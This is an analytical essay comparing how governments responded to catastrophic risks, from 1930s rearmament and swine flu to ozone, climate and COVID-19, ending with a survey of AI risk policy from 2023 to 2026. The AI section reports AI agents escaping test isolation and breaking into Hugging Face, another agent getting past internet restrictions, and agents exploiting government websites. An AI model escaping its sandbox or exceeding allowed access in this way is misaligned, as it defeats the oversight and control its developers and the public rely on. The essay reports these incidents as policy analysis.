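Dread fits British rearmament well. Bombing was new, catastrophic and seemed impossible to stop, and ministers paid for protection against it years before they paid for an army to help France. Dread also fits the American response to swine flu in 1976, when the memory of the 1918 pandemic led the government to start a national vaccination programme after 13 cases. But in January 2020 the coronavirus was new, invisible, sometimes fatal and out of control in a large city, and British ministers still responded slowly. So dread seems to explain which dangers governments spend money on better than it explains when they start spending.

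### Experience and description

Weber (2006) argues in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* that worry drives people to take precautions, and that personal experience produces worry more effectively than statistics do. Her main evidence is a pair of card experiments that she published with Sharoni Shafir and Ann-Renée Blais in 2004. One of the choices was between a deck in which every card paid $9 and a deck in which 45 cards paid $10 and five paid nothing. In one experiment, people turned over as many cards as they liked before choosing a deck for a real draw, and 24 per cent chose the $9 deck. In the other, people saw charts of what each deck contained, and 72 per cent chose the $9 deck.

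Weber explains the difference by the weight people give to recent events. They underrate a rare loss because it usually has not happened lately, then overrate it for a while after it does. Another, simpler cause is that people may never see a rare event at all. If each card has a one-in-ten chance of being blank, someone who turns over ten cards has a 35 per cent chance of never seeing a blank. An official with a 30-year career has about a 74 per cent chance of never meeting a once-in-a-century disaster.

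The experiments show that people tend to underrate a rare loss they have never experienced. Weber infers that global warming fails to frighten people for the same reason, but she did not test this. The experiments also don't show that statistics fail to move people, because those who read the charts gave the rare loss more weight. Turning over cards and reading charts led to different choices even when no rare event was involved. When the choice was between a certain $1 and an even chance of $2, 58 per cent took the certain dollar after turning over cards, but only 24 per cent did after reading the charts.

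Dutt and Gonzalez's similar experiments with climate risks come closer to fitting the historical cases. People who read a description of the risk were more likely to gamble when the harm would come late than when it would come early, but timing made no difference among people who learned by experience. This suggests that delay weakens written warnings in particular, the form most official warnings take.

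In these cases, the kind of experience a government had seems to matter more than whether it had any. SARS and MERS made Taiwan and South Korea quick to act in 2020, while the mild pandemic of 2009 probably made Britain slower. British ministers in the 1930s had lived through a terrible war with Germany and concluded that they should never send another army to France.

### Terrorism and climate change

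The fullest attempt to apply this psychology to national policy is by Sunstein, who also compared the ozone and Kyoto treaties. Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, starts from a puzzle. The United States reacted aggressively to terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and did very little about climate change, although both could be catastrophic. The Iraq War alone cost the country more than it had expected the Kyoto Protocol to cost. His explanation runs as follows:

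1. People make a rough comparison of costs and benefits in their heads.
2. Most Americans believed that strong measures against terrorism would bring them large benefits soon, at an acceptable cost. They thought that strong measures on climate would not help Americans much in the near future, and were unwilling to pay a lot for them.
3. Several habits of thought distort this comparison. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example (the availability heuristic). When an outcome arouses strong feelings, they largely ignore its odds (probability neglect). They also react more strongly to outrageous acts, and care too little about the distant future.
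4. Americans will therefore support serious action on climate only if the cost seems low, or if new information, perhaps from a dramatic event, persuades them that they have much to gain fairly soon.

Experiments support parts of the third step. In 1993, Eric Johnson and colleagues asked people what they would pay for flight insurance. Respondents offered an average of $14.12 for cover against death from terrorism and $12.03 for cover against death from any cause, which includes terrorism. In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found that people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. The payments in both studies were hypothetical, and using these habits to explain a whole country's policy is an interpretation.

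The cost comparison is also uneven, because it compares the war's actual cost with Kyoto's expected cost. Before the invasion, the White House budget director estimated that the war would cost $50 billion to $60 billion, so Americans were not knowingly choosing the more expensive policy. Iraq also had no part in the 2001 attacks, so the war is a doubtful measure of what the country would pay to prevent terrorism.

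A bigger difficulty is that the attacks were sudden, deliberate, outrageous and on American soil, so comparing them with climate change can't show which of these features mattered. The 1930s help a little, because Britain and the United States responded slowly to Hitler, a deliberate and outrageous threat who had not yet attacked either country.

Sunstein's prediction has held up moderately well since 2007. Clean energy became cheaper, and the 2022 climate law relied on subsidies, which fits his first condition. Dramatic weather might have met his second condition, but it has so far changed opinion only a little. In 2025, Congress cut most of the subsidies short.

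### Costs, remedies and experts

Cost fits the record better than most of the psychological factors do. Governments acted early on CFCs and swine flu, where action was cheap, and late on carbon dioxide and on preparing an army to send to France, where it was expensive. Pandemic preparedness and the British lockdown are exceptions. Governments keep neglecting preparedness even though it is cheap, perhaps because voters rarely notice it. The lockdown was by far the most expensive measure in the table, but ministers imposed it within weeks, once their advisers expected hospitals to be overwhelmed.

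Politicians may also overestimate how much voters will punish them for unpopular policies. In an essay written during the pandemic, Weber points to New York's 2003 ban on smoking in restaurants and bars and British Columbia's 2008 carbon tax. Both were unpopular at first, but the leaders responsible won re-election. However, Weber chose these examples because they went well, and British Columbia dropped the tax for consumers in 2025.

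Kingdon is right that a ready remedy makes action possible, but it can also make officials stop thinking about alternatives. It helped efforts to protect the ozone layer, because pump sprays were already on sale when the United States banned CFC aerosols. It did harm during the 1976 swine flu scare, when officials had a familiar vaccine to order and gave too little thought to what would lead them to stockpile it rather than use it. In 2020, Britain had a plan for flu and applied it to a virus that behaved differently.

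People can also stop paying attention to a problem once they have adopted a remedy. Weber describes a "single-action bias", in which people take one step against a danger, feel they have dealt with it, and stop looking. She cites a study in which radiologists stopped searching an X-ray once they had found one abnormality. The lull in American interest in ozone loss after the aerosol ban looks like the same bias, though industry lobbying and lower estimates of the loss also contributed.

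Agreement among experts is a poor guide to what governments do. Ford's experts unanimously backed his swine flu vaccination programme in 1976. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about the ozone hole, but they have not cut emissions on the scale that Charney's central estimate of warming seemed to require, though that estimate has held up since 1979. Organised opposition helps to explain American policy on climate and on the war in Europe, but the American government failed to replace the masks in its stockpile even though hardly anyone lobbied against it.

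Bodies whose job is to watch for danger have an equally mixed record. The Committee of Imperial Defence reaffirmed the Ten Year Rule months before Japan invaded Manchuria, and the CDC was too quick to recommend mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. Such a body makes it likely that somebody will write a warning down, but how ministers respond depends on other things.

Setting ozone aside, these governments made large sacrifices only after their expectations about the near future changed. The occupation of Austria changed expectations in Britain, the fall of France did so in the United States, and in March 2020 officials realised that there were several times as many infections as they had thought. In terms of the rule for urgency, leaders' estimates of *p* or *L* rose sharply. This explanation can easily become circular, because a historian may treat the fact that leaders acted as evidence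 that they were alarmed. It is most convincing for 1940, because Gallup asked Americans both before and after France fell which side they expected to win.

Officials themselves often think that governments act on catastrophic risks only after a disaster of some size. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on policy for biotechnology or AI, including civil servants in Britain, the United States Congress, the European Commission and the United Nations. Several expressed this view. Early in 2020, a United Nations official responsible for health security told them that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Nathan and Hyams found the interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations, and interviews can show only what people believe. The ozone treaty suggests that governments sometimes act without a disaster.

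### Super wicked problems

Some researchers think the structure of a problem matters more than how people perceive it. In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described planning problems with no clear solution or end point as "wicked", and listed ten features they share. Critics complained that the list fitted almost any policy problem. Auld and colleagues drew up a narrower list of four features to describe climate change as "super wicked", and later applied it to COVID-19. The first two columns below summarise their comparison, and the third applies the same list to ozone.

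| Feature | Climate | COVID-19 | Ozone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time is running out | Over years and decades | Over hours and days | Over years and decades |
| No central authority | Emissions do the same harm wherever they come from | The disease crosses borders | CFCs do the same harm wherever they come from |
| Those who cause the problem also want to solve it | People depend on a high-carbon economy | People benefit from the contacts that spread the disease | People wanted sprays and refrigerators |
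| Policies discount the future irrationally | Governments weaken their promises as the date approaches | Governments act strongly but may neglect later harm | Governments kept their promises and tightened them |

Time is a tighter constraint on climate change than on an issue like gun control, where campaigners who lose can try again in ten years with much the same prospects. Auld and colleagues conclude that governments should settle their goals before a pandemic, including how much weight to give the economy, and then be ready to change the measures quickly. Airports, for example, began by checking passengers' temperatures because this suited SARS, but people without symptoms could pass on the new virus. They also warn that governments in a hurry focus on visible harm and miss the rest, and cite long school closures as a possible example.

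This interpretation is based on two cases and no experiment. It is sensible advice, but the ozone column suggests that the list can't predict what governments will do. Ozone depletion had the first three features, and it lacks the fourth only because governments kept their promises, which is what needs explaining. The list also omits the fact that a few dozen companies made nearly all the CFCs.

### Too many factors for seven cases

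Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of nine factors. If each factor is either present or absent, there are 512 possible combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven.

A good fit can also easily arise by chance. Suppose somebody filled in the table by tossing a coin for each factor in each case. Each row would have a 12.5 per cent chance of matching whether the government acted in time in at least six of the seven cases, or of matching the opposite in at least six, which would look just as impressive. With nine rows, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one would fit that well.

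The cases aren't independent either. The memory of the 1918 flu shaped the 1976 swine flu programme, and the mild pandemic of 2009 probably affected how Britain read the early figures in 2020. The Montreal Protocol gave governments a model for a climate treaty. Britain and the United States both reacted to the same German army, and the American reaction depended on how the British and French had fared against it.

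Comparisons are more informative when most things stay the same. Americans and Europeans had the same science about CFCs, but their industries differed. Taiwan and Britain faced the same virus with different memories of earlier epidemics. In both April and June 1940, the United States had the same president and was separated from the same adversary by the same ocean, but by late June Germany had defeated France. The cases in each comparison still differ in several other ways, but these comparisons rule out more explanations than the full table does.

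### Warnings that did not come true

Knowing how events turned out changes how people judge the earlier warnings. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war. Those who were told the result thought it had been more likely from the start, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The same effect applies to anyone who reads Rumbold's despatch on *Mein Kampf* today.

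The choice of cases adds to the problem. In a hypothetical example, experts issue 100 warnings, ten of which are correct. The government acts on half of the correct warnings and half of the false ones, and its action always works. Five disasters follow, each preceded by an ignored warning that historians can find in the archives. If historians study only these disasters, every warning they examine is correct, even though 90 of the 100 were false. Nothing happens after the 50 warnings the government acts on. Its action prevents a disaster in five of those cases and wastes money in the other 45, but outside observers can't tell them apart.

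This is the prevention paradox, in which successful action looks unnecessary. (Epidemiologists also use the name for measures that help a population a lot but each person very little.)

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is the standard example. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. The Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on repairs. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

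The Y2K fault was real. American intelligence lost the use of some satellite data for several days, and a laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Programmers could also test in advance whether a system would fail by setting its clock forward. It is much less clear that the full $100 billion was worth spending. Countries such as Italy and South Korea prepared later and less thoroughly, and had few serious failures. Critics take this as proof of overspending. Defenders reply that those countries used fewer old systems and benefited from repairs that American companies had already paid for. Both are probably partly right, and counting the failures on 1 January 2000 can't settle how much of the spending was necessary.

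People can also use the prevention paradox to excuse a bad forecast. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed a few million at most. Indian farmers raised the wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, largely by planting new varieties. Ehrlich's warning doesn't deserve credit for this, because those varieties had reached India before the book came out. He had also written that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so his forecast was wrong even if such programs prevented the famine.

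Acting on fears of overpopulation also did great harm. In the year 1976–77 the Indian government sterilised about 8 million people, many of them under pressure or by force.

In the late 1960s, a careful official would have found it hard to tell which warnings to believe. President Johnson's science advisers had warned him about carbon dioxide in 1965. Two years later, in a report on the world food problem, they called for an effort unprecedented in human history. Hunger was already killing people, and forecasts put famine in the next decade and the warming around the year 2000. By most of the factors in the table, hunger would have looked more urgent than warming.

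## How governments have treated AI risk since 2023

Officials who deal with AI today face the same difficulty as that careful official of the late 1960s. They have received many warnings, and nobody knows yet which will come true. It is too early to tell whether a government has judged well, but we can see how far each has gone on the four levels of response.

### Before ChatGPT

The American government had an AI policy well before it took much interest in AI risk. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Schiff used Kingdon's three streams to analyse 63 federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. He looked for what usually brings a problem to officials' attention, such as focusing events and worsening statistics. He found little of this about social or ethical harm, and much more about economic growth and competition with other countries.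 Officials often mentioned ethics in general terms but seldom turned it into specific policy.

Governments write strategies partly to promote a technology, so these documents may understate officials' private worries. They also stop two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### The statement and the Bletchley summit

ChatGPT did no obvious harm, but it let ministers see for themselves what AI could do. On 30 May 2023 several hundred researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement showed officials how seriously to take the danger, but it gave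 no probability and proposed no remedy.

Britain changed course fastest. In March 2023 its government published a "pro-innovation" policy that proposed no new law. By the end of June it had promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced models, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of three AI companies and announced an international summit on AI safety. The change, which Cheung has studied, followed the release of better models that spring and public warnings about them from well-known scientists and the companies themselves, but no disaster. Sunak probably also saw a chance for Britain to lead on something after leaving the European Union.

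The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". So most governments with a large AI industry acknowledged the danger within a year of ChatGPT's release. Several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, but no one could enforce the agreement. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute. Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

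### Paris, February 2025

Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Three weeks later, at the next big AI summit, in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance told other leaders that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private, and the European Union said it would mobilise €200 billion. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the text was too vague about global governance and avoided hard questions of national security. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

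Neither scientists nor the public had become less worried. Two weeks before the Paris summit, an international panel led by Bengio, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, published its first full report on the risks of advanced AI. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and it was still 50 per cent in 2025. In Downs's cycle, the public loses interest once it learns what a solution would cost. With AI, the public stayed worried but leaders gave the risks less attention, mainly because they saw how much money AI might bring in and feared that another country would get it.

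### From the spring of 2026 to the White House accord

In 2026, governments took up AI risk again, this time as a problem of computer security. Britain's AI Security Institute tracks the length of the hacking tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute first found that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Doubling every five months means growing more than fivefold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the earlier rate.

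These models caused alarm in the spring, and the Trump administration responded with an order. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most capable ones. A month later it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, also found that the government and the companies were keeping many details confidential. There are good reasons not to publish a list of what a model can hack, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are demanding.

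In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

The intrusion meets most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since it was sudden, had few precedents and revealed possible future harm. It was less clear at first whom to blame. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

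The companies reacted before any legislature did. Staff raised concerns in a letter, and in August OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In September another agent got past its internet restrictions, and OpenAI paused training again. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote online that the people developing AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. The post has had 175 million views, according to *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for oversight of the leading companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours (*AI leaders beg*, Ya Libnan, 2026, reprinted from Axios).

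Trump rejected new AI guardrails. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Yet before the end of the month Trump had made two agreements on AI safety. After he met President Xi Jinping of China, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would open a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin a regular dialogue. On 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz), the companies promised to monitor what their models can do, set up internal teams for this, work with outside auditors and appoint independent committees to oversee the teams.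 Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is not legally binding.

In October he created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work and keep the United States ahead in AI. The task force met the companies on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates they agreed on. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its controls, and will "aim" to have held the first meeting of its independent committee. These commitments are more specific than the promises of 2023, but companies face no penalty for missing a date.

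Trump has called talk of AI risk a hoax, but his officials have negotiated audits and an incident channel with China, which would make little sense if they believed him. They have not made any of these measures mandatory for companies.

### Britain's warning of 30 November

Andy Burnham became prime minister of Britain in July 2026. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was close to a tipping point, at which it could improve itself without human direction. He relied on a letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, their argument went roughly like this:

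1. AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones, and this trend is accelerating.
2. Self-improvement without human involvement has therefore "come a lot closer in recent months".
3. Current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and there is no reliable evidence that they will be good enough for much more capable systems.
4. On the current course, AI could therefore advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

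The directors said they were "highly uncertain" about the conclusion. Burnham read that part out too, whereas President Ford's advisers did not voice their doubts in 1976.

Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out what he proposed to do. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails:

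- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The institute was to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The government also promised to pass a bill requiring operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

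Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a more prominent issue since he took office less than five months earlier. The Cyprus Mail mentions a series of technology outages, warnings about advanced AI from the Bank of England and a forecast by the National Cyber Security Centre that Britain could face an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. Two days before he spoke, the Department for Work and Pensions disclosed that a cyberattack had forced it to take services offline.

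The attack made the warning easier to believe, but it can't have been the main cause. Burnham had already told the United Nations in September that AI companies were a "multiplier of risk", and the institute had been testing models for three years. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window opened and Britain had specialists with a proposal ready.

The compact's weak point is its timetable, because leaders would not sign it until a summit in November 2027. If the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will have grown about fivefold by then. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit. But the compact also needs the United States, and the White House has reportedly told G20 members to keep their "hands off" new global rules.

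### Money and law

The American institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reports that it gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The British budget is therefore about $80 million, or more than a dollar per person, compared with three cents per person in the United States. In 1976, President Ford asked Congress for more than 13 times the American institute's annual budget to fund the swine flu programme, even without adjusting for inflation.

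Britain's latest budget added £500 million to the £200 million in the previous spending review. This overstates spending on AI risk itself, because some of the money pays for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. These measures are worthwhile and would also help against human hackers, but they would do little about a model that its own developers could not control.

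The European Union has the strongest law. Under its AI Act of 2024, companies that train the largest models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Meta complained that the Commission's guidance went too far and refused to sign it. In July 2026 the EU postponed the act's separate rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment, some to the end of 2027 and others to 2028.

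In the United States, binding rules have come from the states. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will impose similar requirements from January 2027. A first fine of $1 million is small for a company worth hundreds of billions, so the laws' main effect is to give officials information. Some in Washington have tried to stop the states. A 2025 budget bill included a ban on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

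| | Acknowledged | On the leaders' agenda | Funded | Acted on at real cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 2023 | 2023, and again in 2026 | 2023 | Not yet |
| United States (federal) | 2023 | 2023, and again in 2026 | 2024 | Not yet |
| European Union | 2023 | 2023 | 2024 | Partly, from 2025 |

The last entry for the European Union is debatable. The act imposes duties that a powerful industry resents, but as far as is publicly known, it has not stopped any company from training or releasing a model. The companies themselves have made the biggest sacrifices so far. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

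Ya Libnan describes the eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal as "no new laws, no real enforcement". The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the November elections and growing public concern have made Congress more likely to pass safety legislation. In early December, lawmakers were negotiating three measures to tighten export controls on AI chips and related technology, which they might add to a defence bill that must pass by the end of the year.

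### Worry about AI and its rank among problems

Americans tell pollsters that they are worried about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but about four in ten trusted neither party on it.

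Chapman University surveys Americans' fears every year. In its spring 2026 survey, the fear that AI will harm the political process ranked third, just behind the fear of another world war, and the fear that AI will hurt the economy ranked seventh. AI had never been in the top ten before, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), and both fears ranked above climate change. The survey took place before the Hugging Face intrusion, so the intrusion can't explain the result.

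AI ranks much lower when people have to choose between problems. On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues combined, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). In another survey just before the vote, the economy and living costs also ranked well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

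Poll results depend on how pollsters ask the question. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* describes a September Emerson College poll in which AI regulation ranked just behind immigration and petrol prices, a high place for a subject that hardly featured in earlier campaigns. It also describes a Pew survey that let voters name an issue in their own words. Government ethics came second in that survey with only 9 per cent, so AI can't have had more than that.

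Voters who did care about AI may have been worried about its economic and local effects rather than about losing control of it. In the same coverage, half of Pew's respondents were seriously concerned about AI's effect on the economy, and 59 per cent thought badly of politicians who supported data centres near them. A separate poll found that 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Data centres are built in particular places and go through planning hearings, and people can see the effect on their electricity bills. A politician can therefore win votes on AI by opposing a data centre without taking a position on whether AI models are safe.

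Burnham's remark about salience is probably true of ministers, journalists and company executives. These polls suggest that AI has become more salient to American voters too, but mostly as a worry and seldom as the issue that decides their vote, as has been the case with climate change for decades.

### Why governments differ

**Rivalry with China.** Trump's main argument is that the United States leads China in AI and would be in a "very bad position" if it lost. If the two countries are close, a pause by one gives the other an advantage, however great the danger. This explains much of the difference between the American and British positions. Britain isn't competing for first place, so it gives up little by asking the leading countries to slow down.

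The argument is weaker if the American lead is as comfortable as Trump says. A country that is ahead by "a pretty good period" can use some of that time to work on safety. Amodei supports tighter chip controls, which would slow China down and give American companies more time. China signed the Bletchley declaration and agreed to the new dialogue, so it might accept some limits, but nobody has tested this with a serious offer. American voters seem less concerned about the race than their president, since slightly fewer than half told AP-NORC that competing with China was highly important.

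Every government that has warned about AI also wants investment in it. Burnham's new committee is supposed to promote AI's opportunities as well as manage its dangers, and he said that AI was not "all doom". The European Union wrote the strictest law, then postponed part of it when European companies complained that they were falling behind. In mid-November Anthropic went public in the largest share offering in history, so a law that stopped it from training models would now also cost ordinary savers money.

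Governments rely on AI companies for information because the people who know most about the newest models work there. Two days before his warning, Burnham called Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their research and how worried they were. No British law requires a company to hand over a model for testing. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that Britain should make transparency a condition of operating there.

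Britain at least has an institute that can check some of what the government is told. The American institute has an eighth of the funding, and its independence has recently come into question. Its officials work for the Commerce Department but were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This may make them less likely to tell the president, who has called the risk a hoax, that it is real.

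**Expert disagreement.** Officials who ask experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe get very different answers. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the risk above 10 per cent. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, has for years dismissed the idea that today's kind of AI could threaten humanity. Charney's group used a physical calculation to narrow the equivalent dispute about climate, but AI researchers have no such calculation. They can measure how long a task a model can do, but nobody knows how to derive the chance of a catastrophe from that. Ministers who disagree about *p* in the rule for urgency can therefore all claim to be following the experts.

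### The case that the alarm is overstated

Some sceptics think the companies are frightening governments to protect themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Audits and risk assessments are fixed costs. If they came to $5 million a year, they would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion, but half that of a start-up with $10 million. Pankit Desai, head of the security company Sequretek, argues in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that American companies are losing customers to better and cheaper Chinese models, and that their only protection is barriers they define themselves.

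The companies have an interest in which rules governments choose, and officials should read their proposals with this in mind. But that interest doesn't explain everything they have done. Amodei has asked for power to block his own company's models and for a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to build the next one. OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how capable AI becomes compared with people. These measures would restrict the leading companies most. Legislators can also exempt small developers, as California largely does, though the rules then don't cover small models that anyone can download and alter. The British institute, which sells nothing, reached much the same conclusion as the companies. A company with an interest in the rules can also be right, as DuPont was when it supported limits on CFCs.

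A stronger objection is that the evidence of harm is still thin. When Burnham spoke, investigators had not identified who attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, and his office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI. He also said that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but some of that increase may reflect closer scrutiny and more frequent reporting. On the same day, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind the latest encryption standards. Cryptographers were worried enough to set up an emergency review group. However, the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, and the White House says such discoveries are not an "immediate and widespread threat".

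Even if all these incidents are as bad as they look, they don't show that AI could destroy humanity. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in September that he took the warnings from company staff seriously and was concerned about models that exceed their instructions. But he worried more about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and thought the "logical loops" needed to make the danger existential were "quite significant and severe". He spoke two months before the institute's letter, and his government's tone has since changed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a normal technology that will take decades to change society because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. That would give governments time to adapt. Their argument seems right about hospitals and law firms, but much less so about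 hacking, because an attacker doesn't need anyone's permission to adopt a new tool.

Other critics accept the danger but doubt the remedy. Amodei would slow companies down when their models pass certain capability thresholds, but Desai points out that, by Amodei's own admission, nobody has finished working out how to measure them. Until somebody does, a regulator could not enforce the rule. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, cite an October report by Anthropic that some of its agents had exploited flaws in government websites. They see no obvious fix for such behaviour, and think it practically impossible for the technology to come with a guarantee. They want governments to regulate how people use AI and the consequences of that use. Such rules are easier to write into law, because courts already know how to deal with harm done by a product,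 but they don't help when an agent breaks out during a test, before anyone has put it to use, as OpenAI's did in July.

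## What the historical cases can and cannot show about AI

People on all sides of the AI debate appeal to history. Some expect an accident to affect AI as Chernobyl affected nuclear power. Others point to the first weeks of COVID-19, the atomic bomb or the tobacco industry. We can check the premises of each of these arguments.

### Will a warning shot bring action?

A warning shot is an event, less than catastrophic, that makes a larger future danger believable. In a study for Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue roughly as follows:

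1. Countries can't reach an enforceable agreement on the most advanced AI now. The United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China won't let outsiders inspect its models.
2. A crisis makes inaction more costly and weakens whoever could block a deal.
3. International rules have seldom come from foresight alone. Most followed a failure.
4. A serious AI crisis could therefore lead to binding rules, if governments have prepared for it.

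One of the three crises compared is the financial crisis of 2007–08, when banks failed and credit froze in many countries at once. Officials understood how the trouble spread, and central banks already had the power to act. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on the Basel III rules, which make banks hold more capital.

In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded a ransom. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had issued a fix for two months earlier. One researcher stopped it from spreading that evening by registering a domain name, but the attack cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised how it handles such emergencies, but few international rules followed. COVID-19 did far more harm and also led to little lasting international reform. Wilkinson and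 colleagues blame this on disputes about the virus's origin, distrust of experts, a weak WHO and competition for vaccines.

They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting reform under four conditions:

- Nobody can deny the problem.
- It harms all the major powers about equally.
- It occurs in a field where people already accept the authority of technical experts.
- Bodies that can coordinate a response already exist.

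Three cases can't establish four conditions, and hindsight makes the cases seem to fit the conditions better than they do. The financial crisis did not affect the major powers equally, since China's economy grew by about 9 per cent in 2009. COVID-19 hit all of them, and the WHO had existed since 1948. The ozone treaty is evidence against the third premise, because governments signed it before anyone could identify a victim. The study also recommends drafting agreements in advance, citing an American proposal on hydrofluorocarbons that was ready years before governments adopted it in 2016. That is a good argument for having drafts ready, but governments adopted this one without a crisis.

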